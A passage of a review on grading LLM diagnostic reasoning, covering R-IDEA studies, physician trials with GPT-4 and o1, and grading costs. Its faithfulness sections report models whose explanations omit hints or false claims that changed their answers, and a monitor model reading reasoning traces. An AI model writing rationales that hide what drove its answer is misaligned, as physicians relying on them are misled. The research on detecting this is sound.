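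To grade this precisely, graders need to agree on which answers count as correct for each case. Goh and colleagues refined their rubrics on 65 responses from 13 pilot participants before the study began. The rubric gives points for sound reasoning about a wrong candidate, which is fair to the reasoner but obscures how far wrong the reasoning was. Because the grid divides the argument into cells, a grader also learns little about how the writer weighed one finding against another.

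### GPT-4 against residents and attending physicians

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024) used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with 39 physicians at two academic medical centres in Boston. Eighteen were residents, who are still training in their specialty, and 21 were attendings, who have completed that training. Each physician worked through one of 20 simulated teaching cases, and GPT-4 worked through all 20. Each case had four stages: the first complaint and vital signs, further questions to the patient, the physical examination, and test results. At every stage, the physicians and GPT-4 followed the same instructions to write a differential and justify it.

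| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Responses with a perfect score | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 | 16 of 72 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The error rates come from MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. The residents had the lowest scores and by far the fewest errors. R-IDEA measures how fully a writer sets out an argument, and fuller arguments can contain more mistakes, so these real data show the same problem as the invented rationale. According to the hospital's own account, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), GPT-4 made significantly more errors than the residents, and its diagnostic accuracy was about the same as the physicians'.

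In Healio's *Q&A* (2024), Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, called all the errors minor and said that counting some of them might seem like nitpicking. He also found GPT-4's answers "a bit unfocused, sometimes overly general", which R-IDEA does not deduct points for either.

### The Goh trial: physicians with and without GPT-4

Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 improves physicians' own reasoning. In late 2023 they recruited 50 US physicians, 26 attendings and 24 residents, and gave each an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Two physicians graded each response with the structured-reflection rubric, without knowing which group it came from. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case and mixed its answers in with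 the physicians' before grading.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of about 8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was surprising because one group of physicians had been able to use the same model.

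The 92% figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on 18 responses to six cases. The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several rounds, while the physicians received no training in using the chatbot and spent about nine minutes on each case.

McDuff and colleagues also ran a randomized trial of AI assistance in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Goh trial as the only one. They randomly assigned clinicians to work on 302 published NEJM cases with either search tools alone or search tools plus AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis. The right diagnosis appeared on 51.7% of the clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses with AMIE and 44.4% with search alone, a significant difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict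 with the Goh trial's result, because AMIE helped clinicians name the disease, while most of the points in the Goh trial were for weighing the evidence.

### A reasoning model takes the same tests

The *Science* experiments on emergency patients were part of a larger study that reused the cases of both earlier groups. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview and, for the emergency patients, its successor o1. An earlier version of the title included the word "superhuman".

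On the 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect R-IDEA score for 78 of its 80 responses. Its median score on the Goh trial's six cases was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4, but the difference was not significant. Two physicians gave Bond scores to its differentials for 143 NEJM cases. The differential included the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, and the first diagnosis listed was correct in 52%.

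The abstract overstates the results in saying that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. On the six Goh cases, its estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 20 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. The model also did not include significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous enough that a physician should consider them even if they are unlikely. On the teaching cases, two physicians graded o1-preview's responses, but the scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from the earlier study. If the new graders were more generous than the old ones, that would account for some of the model's lead.

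Another experiment tested the probabilities that appear in a Bayesian rationale. The model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and the researchers compared its estimates with ranges that experts had drawn from published studies. In a case of suspected urinary tract infection, the experts put the probability after a positive test at 8.3% or less. According to the 2024 version of the paper, o1-preview's median estimate was 90%, and the median among 553 clinicians was 80%. o1-preview did much better on a heart case, where its estimate of 10.9% fell within the reference range of 2% to 11%, while the clinicians' median was 70%. R-IDEA gives no points for accurate probabilities, so a rationale could contain the 90% figure and still score 10.

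### Real emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the closest of these studies to ordinary practice. It used the records of 76 patients whom the Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency room. For three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two attending physicians each wrote a differential using only the information recorded by then. Two other attendings, who had read the full record to establish the final diagnosis, gave each list a Bond score. The table shows how often the lists scored 4 or 5.

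| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The triage result is the most informative. At that point the record contained little more than the nurse's notes and the vital signs, and o1's lead was largest. At the two later points, the record also included the treating physicians' notes on their own decisions, so o1 and the two comparison physicians were partly reviewing a diagnosis that someone else had already worked out.

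Giving a second opinion from a written record is only part of emergency medicine. The two comparison physicians were internists who never saw the patients, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis.

Physician grading is also slow compared with the pace of new model releases. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and newer models had replaced it by the time the results appeared in *Science* in April 2026. *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also covered older models. It came out in December 2025 and covered GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5, all from 2024 or earlier.

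In Cui's study, two physicians scored answers to 50 published cases on a 10-point rubric that included logic, coverage and relevance. But an answer with the correct diagnosis received all 10 points, and the graders used the other criteria only for partly correct answers. GPT-4o's median score of 10 therefore mainly measures diagnostic accuracy, and the graders' high kappa of 0.9 mainly measures their agreement about which diagnoses were correct.

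### What do high scores show?

Critics object that these rubrics reward written thoroughness, which a model can produce with almost no effort. A physician who is sure of a diagnosis has little reason to write out the case against three others. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the Substack author allenlimd makes this argument about another part of the *Science* study. In that part, o1-preview scored 89% on five cases about managing patients, while physicians with their usual references scored 34%. If the rubric gives points for each item on a long list, some of that gap reflects how much the model wrote.

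The objection about verbosity is strong for R-IDEA, given how few points trainees earn for explaining alternatives, but weaker for the differentials. In the emergency experiment, every list had at most five diagnoses and no explanations, so o1 could not gain by writing more. McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's lists to the length of the clinicians', and its accuracy stayed at about 59%, compared with 34% for clinicians without help. Thoroughness also has some value, because a reader can only check reasoning that is written down.

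With 78 of 80 responses already given perfect scores, a better model could improve on only two, so R-IDEA can no longer rank models on those cases. Scores near the maximum also make it harder to tell whether the graders are reliable. When two physicians scored o1-preview's plans for further tests, they agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans got top marks.

Scores can fall again when the cases are harder or the graders are stricter. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, GPT-4 without special training had a median R-IDEA score of 7.5 on ten cases, not significantly different from the residents' 7.0. A score of 7 or more counted as high in that study. Cabral and colleagues required at least 8, and Schaye and colleagues required at least 6, so the shares of high scores are not directly comparable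 across the three studies.

As with MAI-DxO, memorized cases may have raised the scores. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on NEJM cases from before and after its training data ended. The model included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones (p = 0.59). This is only weak evidence against memorization, because the 109 older cases and 34 newer ones were too few to rule out a real drop of 20 points. McDuff and colleagues had a slightly larger sample of 56 cases that did not overlap with AMIE's training data. AMIE's accuracy was 55.4% on those cases and 59.1% overall.

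Unpublished cases are better evidence. The six in the Goh trial came from a set of 105 that ten expert clinicians had written about real patients for *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, a 1994 study. Researchers have never released the set, to keep it usable as a test. GPT-4 and o1-preview both had median scores above 90% on the six cases, and o1 also did well on the emergency records, which were not public either. Memorized answers therefore can't explain the results as a whole, although six cases are too few to show how well a model would do on other cases.

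Style is the hardest problem to solve, because a grader who recognizes a model's writing may score it more kindly or more harshly even when researchers have removed the labels. In the emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the names of the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and put everything into the same ranked format. This worked, as one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI. But the procedure also removed all explanation, so the best-blinded comparison between a model and physicians covers only lists of diagnoses. These studies have not tested full written arguments as strictly, even though style is easiest to recognize in them. An editor could rewrite all the arguments in the same style for such a test, but might repair a weak argument or damage a good one.

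## What a rationale tells the physician who reads it

Savage and colleagues argue that physicians can judge whether a model's diagnosis is likely to be right by checking the facts and logic in its rationale. They add that a rationale without mistakes doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

The argument could hold in either of two ways. Mistakes in the rationale might be a warning sign, whatever caused them, as long as they are more common with wrong diagnoses than with right ones. Or the rationale might be faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, so a physician can inspect the method.

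### The US rule on independent review

US law relies on a similar idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when making a decision about a patient.

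The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this criterion. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

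A rationale could supply some of the information about the patient, but not the evidence that the software works. According to the guidance, clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. An unfaithful rationale does not show them this, even if it is medically sound.

The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. A tool meant for emergencies like that of the hip patient, whose oxygen saturation was 81%, would probably fail for that reason alone. The agency warns of automation bias too, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows stronger when people are in a hurry.

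### Mistakes as a warning sign

Savage and colleagues tested how well mistakes in a rationale predict a wrong diagnosis. Two physicians read the first 100 rationales GPT-4 wrote with the differential diagnosis prompt and noted inaccuracies and false logic. They did not see the exam question, the correct answer or the grade GPT-4's answer had received. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales behind wrong diagnoses and 18% of those behind right ones.

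What a physician needs to know is the reverse: how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong, given a mistake in the rationale. That also depends on how often the model is wrong overall. GPT-4 was right on 78% of all the questions with this prompt, so 1,000 diagnoses would divide roughly as follows:

| | Error in rationale | No error found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 143 | 77 | 220 |
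| Right diagnosis | 140 | 640 | 780 |
| Total | 283 | 717 | 1,000 |

The diagnosis is wrong in 143 of the 283 cases where the rationale contains an error (about half), and in 77 of the 717 where it doesn't (about 11%). Overall, 22% of diagnoses are wrong, so the rationale helps a physician judge how likely a given diagnosis is to be wrong. But a physician who accepted every diagnosis with an error-free rationale would accept 77 wrong ones, about a third of the model's mistakes.

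These figures are rough. The article gives percentages without counts, but they fit a sample with 17 wrong diagnoses, 11 of which had errors in the rationale. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 41% and 83%. The published numbers also conflict. Rationales for right diagnoses averaged 0.11 inaccuracies each, but if 18% of them had at least one, the average must be at least 0.18. The reviewers may have counted inaccuracies and false logic separately. If 0.11 is the correct average for all errors, at most 11% of those rationales had one, and at least 62% of all rationales with errors would accompany wrong diagnoses.

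Savage and colleagues hid the question from the reviewers to imitate a physician who assesses a model's interpretation without examining the patient, but this also limited what the reviewers could find. They could reject the invented claim, described earlier, that fat embolism is a bone marrow infection. They could not know that the case mentions no antibiotics or that the rationale had left out the petechiae. A physician with the chart might catch more, though the reviewers had the advantage of looking for mistakes with no patient waiting.

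If a better model were right 95% of the time and its rationales had the same error rates, only 16% of the rationales with errors would belong to wrong diagnoses. An error in a rationale would then usually be a false alarm, and physicians might start to ignore such errors.

### How researchers test faithfulness

None of this requires the rationale to reflect how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. Researchers test whether a rationale does by changing the question. In a hint test, they ask the question once as written and once with a clue pointing to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the clue influenced it, and they check whether the explanation mentions the clue. In an altered-finding test, they change or remove a fact about the patient and see how much the answer shifts. They then compare the shift with the importance the explanation gave to that fact.

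*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, is an early and widely cited example. In one of its tests, the correct option was in the same position in all the worked examples in the prompt. Models became more likely to choose the option in that position on new questions, but gave other reasons for their choices.

Afolabi and colleagues repeated this test on medical questions with three commercial models from 2025, and the pattern had almost no effect. When it pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option only 1% or 2% of the time. Newer models may be more robust, or the questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter. Yet, as described earlier, the same models usually followed an explicit hint such as "The correct answer is option B". A model could reasonably treat that sentence as information from the user, but its rationale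 is unfaithful if it gives a medical argument for option B and leaves out the hint. Claude was the only model that often mentioned the hint, and it followed the hint about as often as the others did.

### False evidence and bare assertions

A larger medical test separates what a model writes in its reasoning trace from what it shows the reader. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the sentence gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option. In another, it only asserted that the option was correct. They then checked whether the sentence appeared in the visible response for a subset of 1,153 questions.

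| Model | Chose the false option after evidence | Chose it after assertion | Response omitted evidence | Response omitted assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models adopted a bare assertion more often than fabricated evidence, and mentioned it less often. A model that rejects an irrelevant claim has little reason to mention it, so an omission is not always a fault. GPT-5.4 had chosen the false option in 2% of the responses that did not mention the fabricated evidence, and in 61% of those that did not mention the assertion. A physician who reads only the response cannot tell whether a model that omits a claim has rejected it or adopted it.

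The reasoning traces mentioned the false sentence much more often than the responses did. It appeared in 81% to 98% of traces from the two models with readable traces (OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full trace), so the models often left it out of the response even when it was in the trace. To measure how much this omission matters, Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for decisions influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% from any model's responses. These are its best results, and the researchers developed its instructions on the same data, so it would probably do worse on new questions.

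Some traces led to the false answer without mentioning the false sentence. To find where the sentence took effect, the researchers cut 40 such traces from the DeepSeek model at various points. They attached the first part of each to the original question, without the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still tended to reach the false answer, the sentence had already influenced the reasoning up to that point. When the sentence gave fabricated evidence, the chance of the false answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the typical trace. When it was an assertion, the chance reached 50% nearly three quarters of the way through, though a model may also settle on its answer late on ordinary questions.

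*Thought Branches* (2025) developed the method on general questions to distinguish whether a hint leads to plainly illogical reasoning or adds a slight bias to many steps. Linzmayer and Elhadad's results fit the second possibility. If that is right, a physician may find no sentence in the argument that is obviously wrong.

### The physician's own opinion as a hint

Hospital charts don't contain hints like "the correct answer is B", but they may contain an earlier misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note. The effect of a claim also depends on its source. An unattributed assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the false option by 53 percentage points, compared with 71 points when the assertion came from an authority and 4 when it came from the patient.

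Physicians can also supply the hint themselves. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 NEJM cases, with and without a clinician's list of likely diagnoses, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the list came from an expert, the share of responses that included at least three of its diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was unaffected.

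The models presented the borrowed diagnoses as part of their own analysis, so a physician who types in a suspicion and gets back a rationale supporting it may be reading their own opinion in more polished form. Lopez and colleagues found a partial remedy. In the three models they tested, stating that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones.

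### Altering the patient's findings

Changing the findings in a case can show that a rationale omits a fact that influenced the answer, even when the prompt contains no outside hint. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed details in medical questions and collected 50 responses to each version. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival influenced Claude's answers more than any other factor, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned the vital signs and the patient's refusal of further treatment, which had much less influence, so a physician reading the explanations would check the wrong facts.

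*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* started from the explanation, removing each clinical concept that a model had cited and asking the question again. In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Across six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

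In this test, as mentioned earlier, explanations of wrong answers scored higher for faithfulness than explanations of right ones (0.40 against 0.21). Part of that gap may be noise. The models sometimes gave different answers when asked the identical question again, and faithfulness scores tended to be highest on the questions where a model's answers varied most. An uncertain model can change its answer by chance when a concept is removed, and the test counts this as proof that the concept mattered. Since models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, explanations of wrong answers would look more faithful than they are.

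A finding can also affect how strongly a model prefers a diagnosis without changing its answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) measured how strongly models preferred one diagnosis over its rivals. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, reduced one model's preference for that diagnosis by 9.5 points on the audit's scale, but the model still chose it. In another model, a reduction of only 6.1 points changed the diagnosis. A test that records only the final answer would not detect the larger effect.

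Researchers also disagree about whether omitting an influence makes a rationale unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is partly right, because any readable explanation leaves out some influences and can be incomplete without being false. But the distinction doesn't help a physician much if the missing influence decided the diagnosis. Conversely, Jiang and colleagues point out that a change in the answer after an alteration does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

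How often models mention hints also depends on how the hints are worded. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that in general tests, reasoning models often mentioned hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) used more explicit hints, such as one attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, and acknowledges that these may make models more likely both to follow a hint and to mention it. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but the studies consistently show that a convincing explanation can leave out something that changed the answer.

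### Explanations make physicians agree more

Rationales also affect the people who read them. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to explain why patients' complaints fitted the diagnoses a doctor had already made. Three experienced doctors read the explanations and judged whether each of 500 diagnoses was a valid hypothesis. They later judged nearly the same set without explanations. Each doctor's acceptance rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with explanations.

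The model was only defending someone else's diagnosis, so its explanations could not be faithful accounts of how anyone had reached it. Doctors still agreed more with the diagnoses when they saw the explanations. Some of that difference may come from the order, because they always saw the explained version first. Greater agreement isn't necessarily harmful, since many of the diagnoses were presumably right.

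The doctors also missed mistakes they could have caught. One of the researchers, who had medical training, reviewed 40 explanations that at least two doctors had flagged and counted 24 cases of invented symptoms, while the doctors' comments had identified 12. A doctor can find an invented symptom by comparing the explanation with the patient's complaints, without knowing how the model works.

### Does the format of the explanation matter?

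In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 NEJM cases with scans. One group had no help from a model. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

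Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve scores over working alone. The rationale's benefit is more encouraging than the small, non-significant one in the Goh trial, where physicians used the chatbot however they liked.

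Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognize the model's errors. The data support this only in comparison with radiologists who saw the list of five. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 30% of answers in the step-by-step group repeated it, compared with 63% to 80% in the list group. But the rate was 25% to 31% among radiologists who saw little or no explanation, so the step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors. The 30% comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right on the other 16.

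Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the plain one, while the first diagnosis on its list of five was correct in 65%. In a subset of cases where every format gave advice of the same quality, the step-by-step rationale had no significant advantage. But that subset left out the cases on which the formats differed most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format.

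The most worrying result for the idea of independent review is that mistakes in the explanation did not make radiologists in the step-by-step group more cautious. When the diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not. They may have known the answer from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

### Planted errors and supporting evidence

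Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output.

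*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman has drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that gets worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The recommendation instead named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In support, it cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that did not appear in the case.

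Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the first group and 90.5% in the second. These averages include three cases without planted errors. If the harm was limited to the other three, the difference in reasoning scores on those was about 23 points before adjustment. The gap appeared even though physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and only about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

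The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, since everyone received it. But it does show that giving trained physicians the chance to check a recommendation is not enough to cancel out its errors.

Citations raise a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and the system was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign this perception at random,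 and physicians who were already unsure may have judged the citations more generously.

A poor rationale can also lead a physician to reject a correct diagnosis. In one case in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most of the participating physicians had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis. The paper concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt such an answer in high-risk situations. That caution is reasonable, even though the diagnosis in this case was correct.

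### What a sound but unfaithful rationale is good for

Suppose a model arrived at the hip patient's diagnosis of fat embolism immediately, or took it from an earlier note, and only then wrote that petechiae make it more likely than a blood clot. The rationale is unfaithful, but the argument is as good as it would be in a textbook. The physician can confirm that the patient has petechiae and that petechiae favour fat embolism without knowing anything about the model. The physician might also find in the rationale a diagnosis they had not considered, or a test that would distinguish between two candidates. A rationale's soundness is therefore worth grading even when nobody can establish its faithfulness.

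Such a rationale cannot show that the model would notice the petechiae in the next patient, or that it seriously considered a blood clot. It also adds little as a second opinion if the physician has already told the model what they suspect. Bihorac describes a randomized trial with 70 physicians that compared having the AI answer first with having it answer after seeing the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Keeping the opinions separate makes agreement more meaningful but has not been shown to make physicians more accurate. The average reasoning score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not significant.

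A sound rationale is also less reassuring if a model can easily write one for a wrong diagnosis. Savage and colleagues' reviewers found no false logic in 35% of the rationales behind GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. If newer models make fewer mistakes in their rationales but still misdiagnose difficult cases, that share will rise, and a sound rationale will be weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

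A physician can still use the text as a list of claims to check against the patient's record. In the myasthenia gravis case, that would have meant looking for the electromyogram.

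## What physician grading costs and how far physicians agree

A physician needs several minutes to check a rationale against a patient's record. In a study that compares models, the total grading time is those minutes multiplied by the number of cases, models and graders. The study also has to pay physicians to write references, learn the rubric and settle disagreements.

### The parts of the cost

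The largest part is usually the grading itself:

grading cost = cases × models × graders per rationale × minutes per rationale × pay per minute

The grader reads the case and the rationale once and then scores each criterion, so:

minutes per rationale = reading time + criteria × minutes per criterion

Doubling the number of criteria therefore less than doubles the cost. A physician who grades every model's rationale for the same case also saves reading time, but may start comparing the rationales with each other instead of scoring each one against the rubric.

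The other parts, each multiplied by pay per minute, are:

- Writing references: cases × writers per case × minutes per reference
- Training graders: graders × minutes of training
- Settling disagreements: rationales × share in dispute × minutes per dispute

Physicians can write the references once and use them for every later model, but each new model needs fresh grading.

A hypothetical mid-sized study has 100 cases and five models. Four physicians share the grading, with two scoring each rationale on four criteria, and another physician settles disputes. The physicians are paid $120 an hour, or $2 a minute. Each grader spends 3.4 minutes reading a rationale and one minute scoring each criterion, for a total of 7.4 minutes. The 7.4-minute total comes from a published study described below, and all the other values are assumptions.

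| Item | Calculation | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 100 cases × 5 models × 2 graders × 7.4 minutes | 7,400 | $14,800 |
| References | 100 cases × 2 writers × 20 minutes | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| Training | 4 graders × 120 minutes | 480 | $960 |
| Disagreements | 20% of 500 rationales × 10 minutes | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | 12,880 | $25,760 |

Each additional model would add $3,360 and 28 hours of work. The delay may be a bigger problem than the money. The whole budget is about 215 hours, which would take four physicians more than three months if each worked four hours a week.

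### Published times and fees

The 7.4 minutes come from Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They tested twelve models on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions for which experts had written out the reasoning steps. Human grading took an average of 3,708.3 minutes, apparently per model, which gives 7.4 minutes for each of a model's 500 rationales. If that time covered all twelve models, graders would have spent 37 seconds on each rationale, which is too short to read a clinical question and check an argument. The figure could also be the average time each of the ten graders spent across all the models, which would give 6.2 minutes per rationale and barely change the budget.

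If the reported grading time is per model, physicians took about 742 hours to grade all twelve models. With one grader per rationale, that would cost about $89,000 at the assumed rate of $120 an hour. An LLM judge took 310.7 minutes per model, or about 37 seconds per rationale.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) paid graders far less in *ClinDEF*, a benchmark in which models question and diagnose simulated patients. To check their LLM judges against human scores, they paid two licensed physicians and a PhD student with diagnostic training $15 per ten cases, or $675 for 450. At that rate, 450 must be the total number of reviews, probably 150 per person, because three people who each reviewed 450 cases would have earned $2,025. The graders finished within two days. If each worked eight hours a day, a review took about 6.4 minutes and paid about $14 an hour.

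For a simpler task, Tang and colleagues paid half as much per case. Five reviewers each read 200 simulated consultations and judged whether the dialogue gave away the diagnosis and whether it was clinically realistic. They received $15 per 20 cases, or $750 in total.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reports the highest cost, about $40 per case for a specialist panel in VALID, its South African hospital study. Most of that pays for the specialists to diagnose the patient themselves. Two senior specialists reviewed the patient's record separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, a differential and the reasoning behind them. They then decided whether the ward's diagnosis was right before scoring one model's answer. The median record contained 91 images, and the largest had 1,272.

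The $1.50 and $40 figures differ partly because of this extra work. ClinDEF's reviewers read a text dialogue of at most 15 turns about an invented patient whose disease the researchers already knew. Pay matters at least as much. When the VALID researchers repeated their estimate using the salary of a public-sector physician in Nigeria, about $1,200 a year, it fell from $40 to $2. The figures also measure different things, since $1.50 is a fee people accepted and $40 is an estimate based on observed review times and salaries.

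Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what a US hospital would pay. At ClinDEF's rate, the 1,000 gradings in the example budget would cost $1,500 instead of $14,800, but few US specialists would work for $14 an hour. A fee per case also rewards graders for finishing quickly.

Even at its own rates, VALID could not afford to have physicians grade everything. Grading ten models on 300 cases along four scales takes 12,000 scores, so the researchers used a jury of language models for most of them. Juries are cheaper than physicians. In *MedHELM*, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated that three LLM judges would cost at most $960 to grade one model's answers on all 13 free-text benchmarks.

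### Why one grader is not enough

A physician's score depends on the rationale and on how harsh the physician is, what they believe about the disease, and how carefully they read that day. Nobody can separate these influences when each rationale has only one score.

Disagreement among physicians matters less for ranking models. If every physician grades an equal share of each model's rationales, a harsh grader lowers all the models' averages alike, and random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases. For ranking, grading 1,000 rationales once may be better than grading 500 twice. But someone who wants to know whether a particular rationale is safe, or whether an LLM judge scored it correctly, needs a reliable score for that rationale.

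Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 model outputs from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians per output. Agreement between clinicians, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, was 0.43 (95% confidence interval, 0.30 to 0.59). Agreement between a jury of language models and the clinicians' average was 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69). The outputs were clinical notes and answers to patients' questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to agreement on diagnostic rationales.

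The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much averaging several graders' scores would help. If one grader's scores have reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for k gives the number of graders needed to reach a target R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A common target for reliability is 0.8. If a single clinician's reliability is 0.43, the number of graders required is k = (0.8 × 0.57) / (0.43 × 0.2) = 5.3, so the study needs six graders per output.

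However, Bedi and colleagues used the ICC for the average of two graders' scores. By the same formula, a single clinician's reliability is only about 0.27, and reaching 0.8 takes eleven graders. The table shows both readings of the ICC, with the cost of grading in the example budget.

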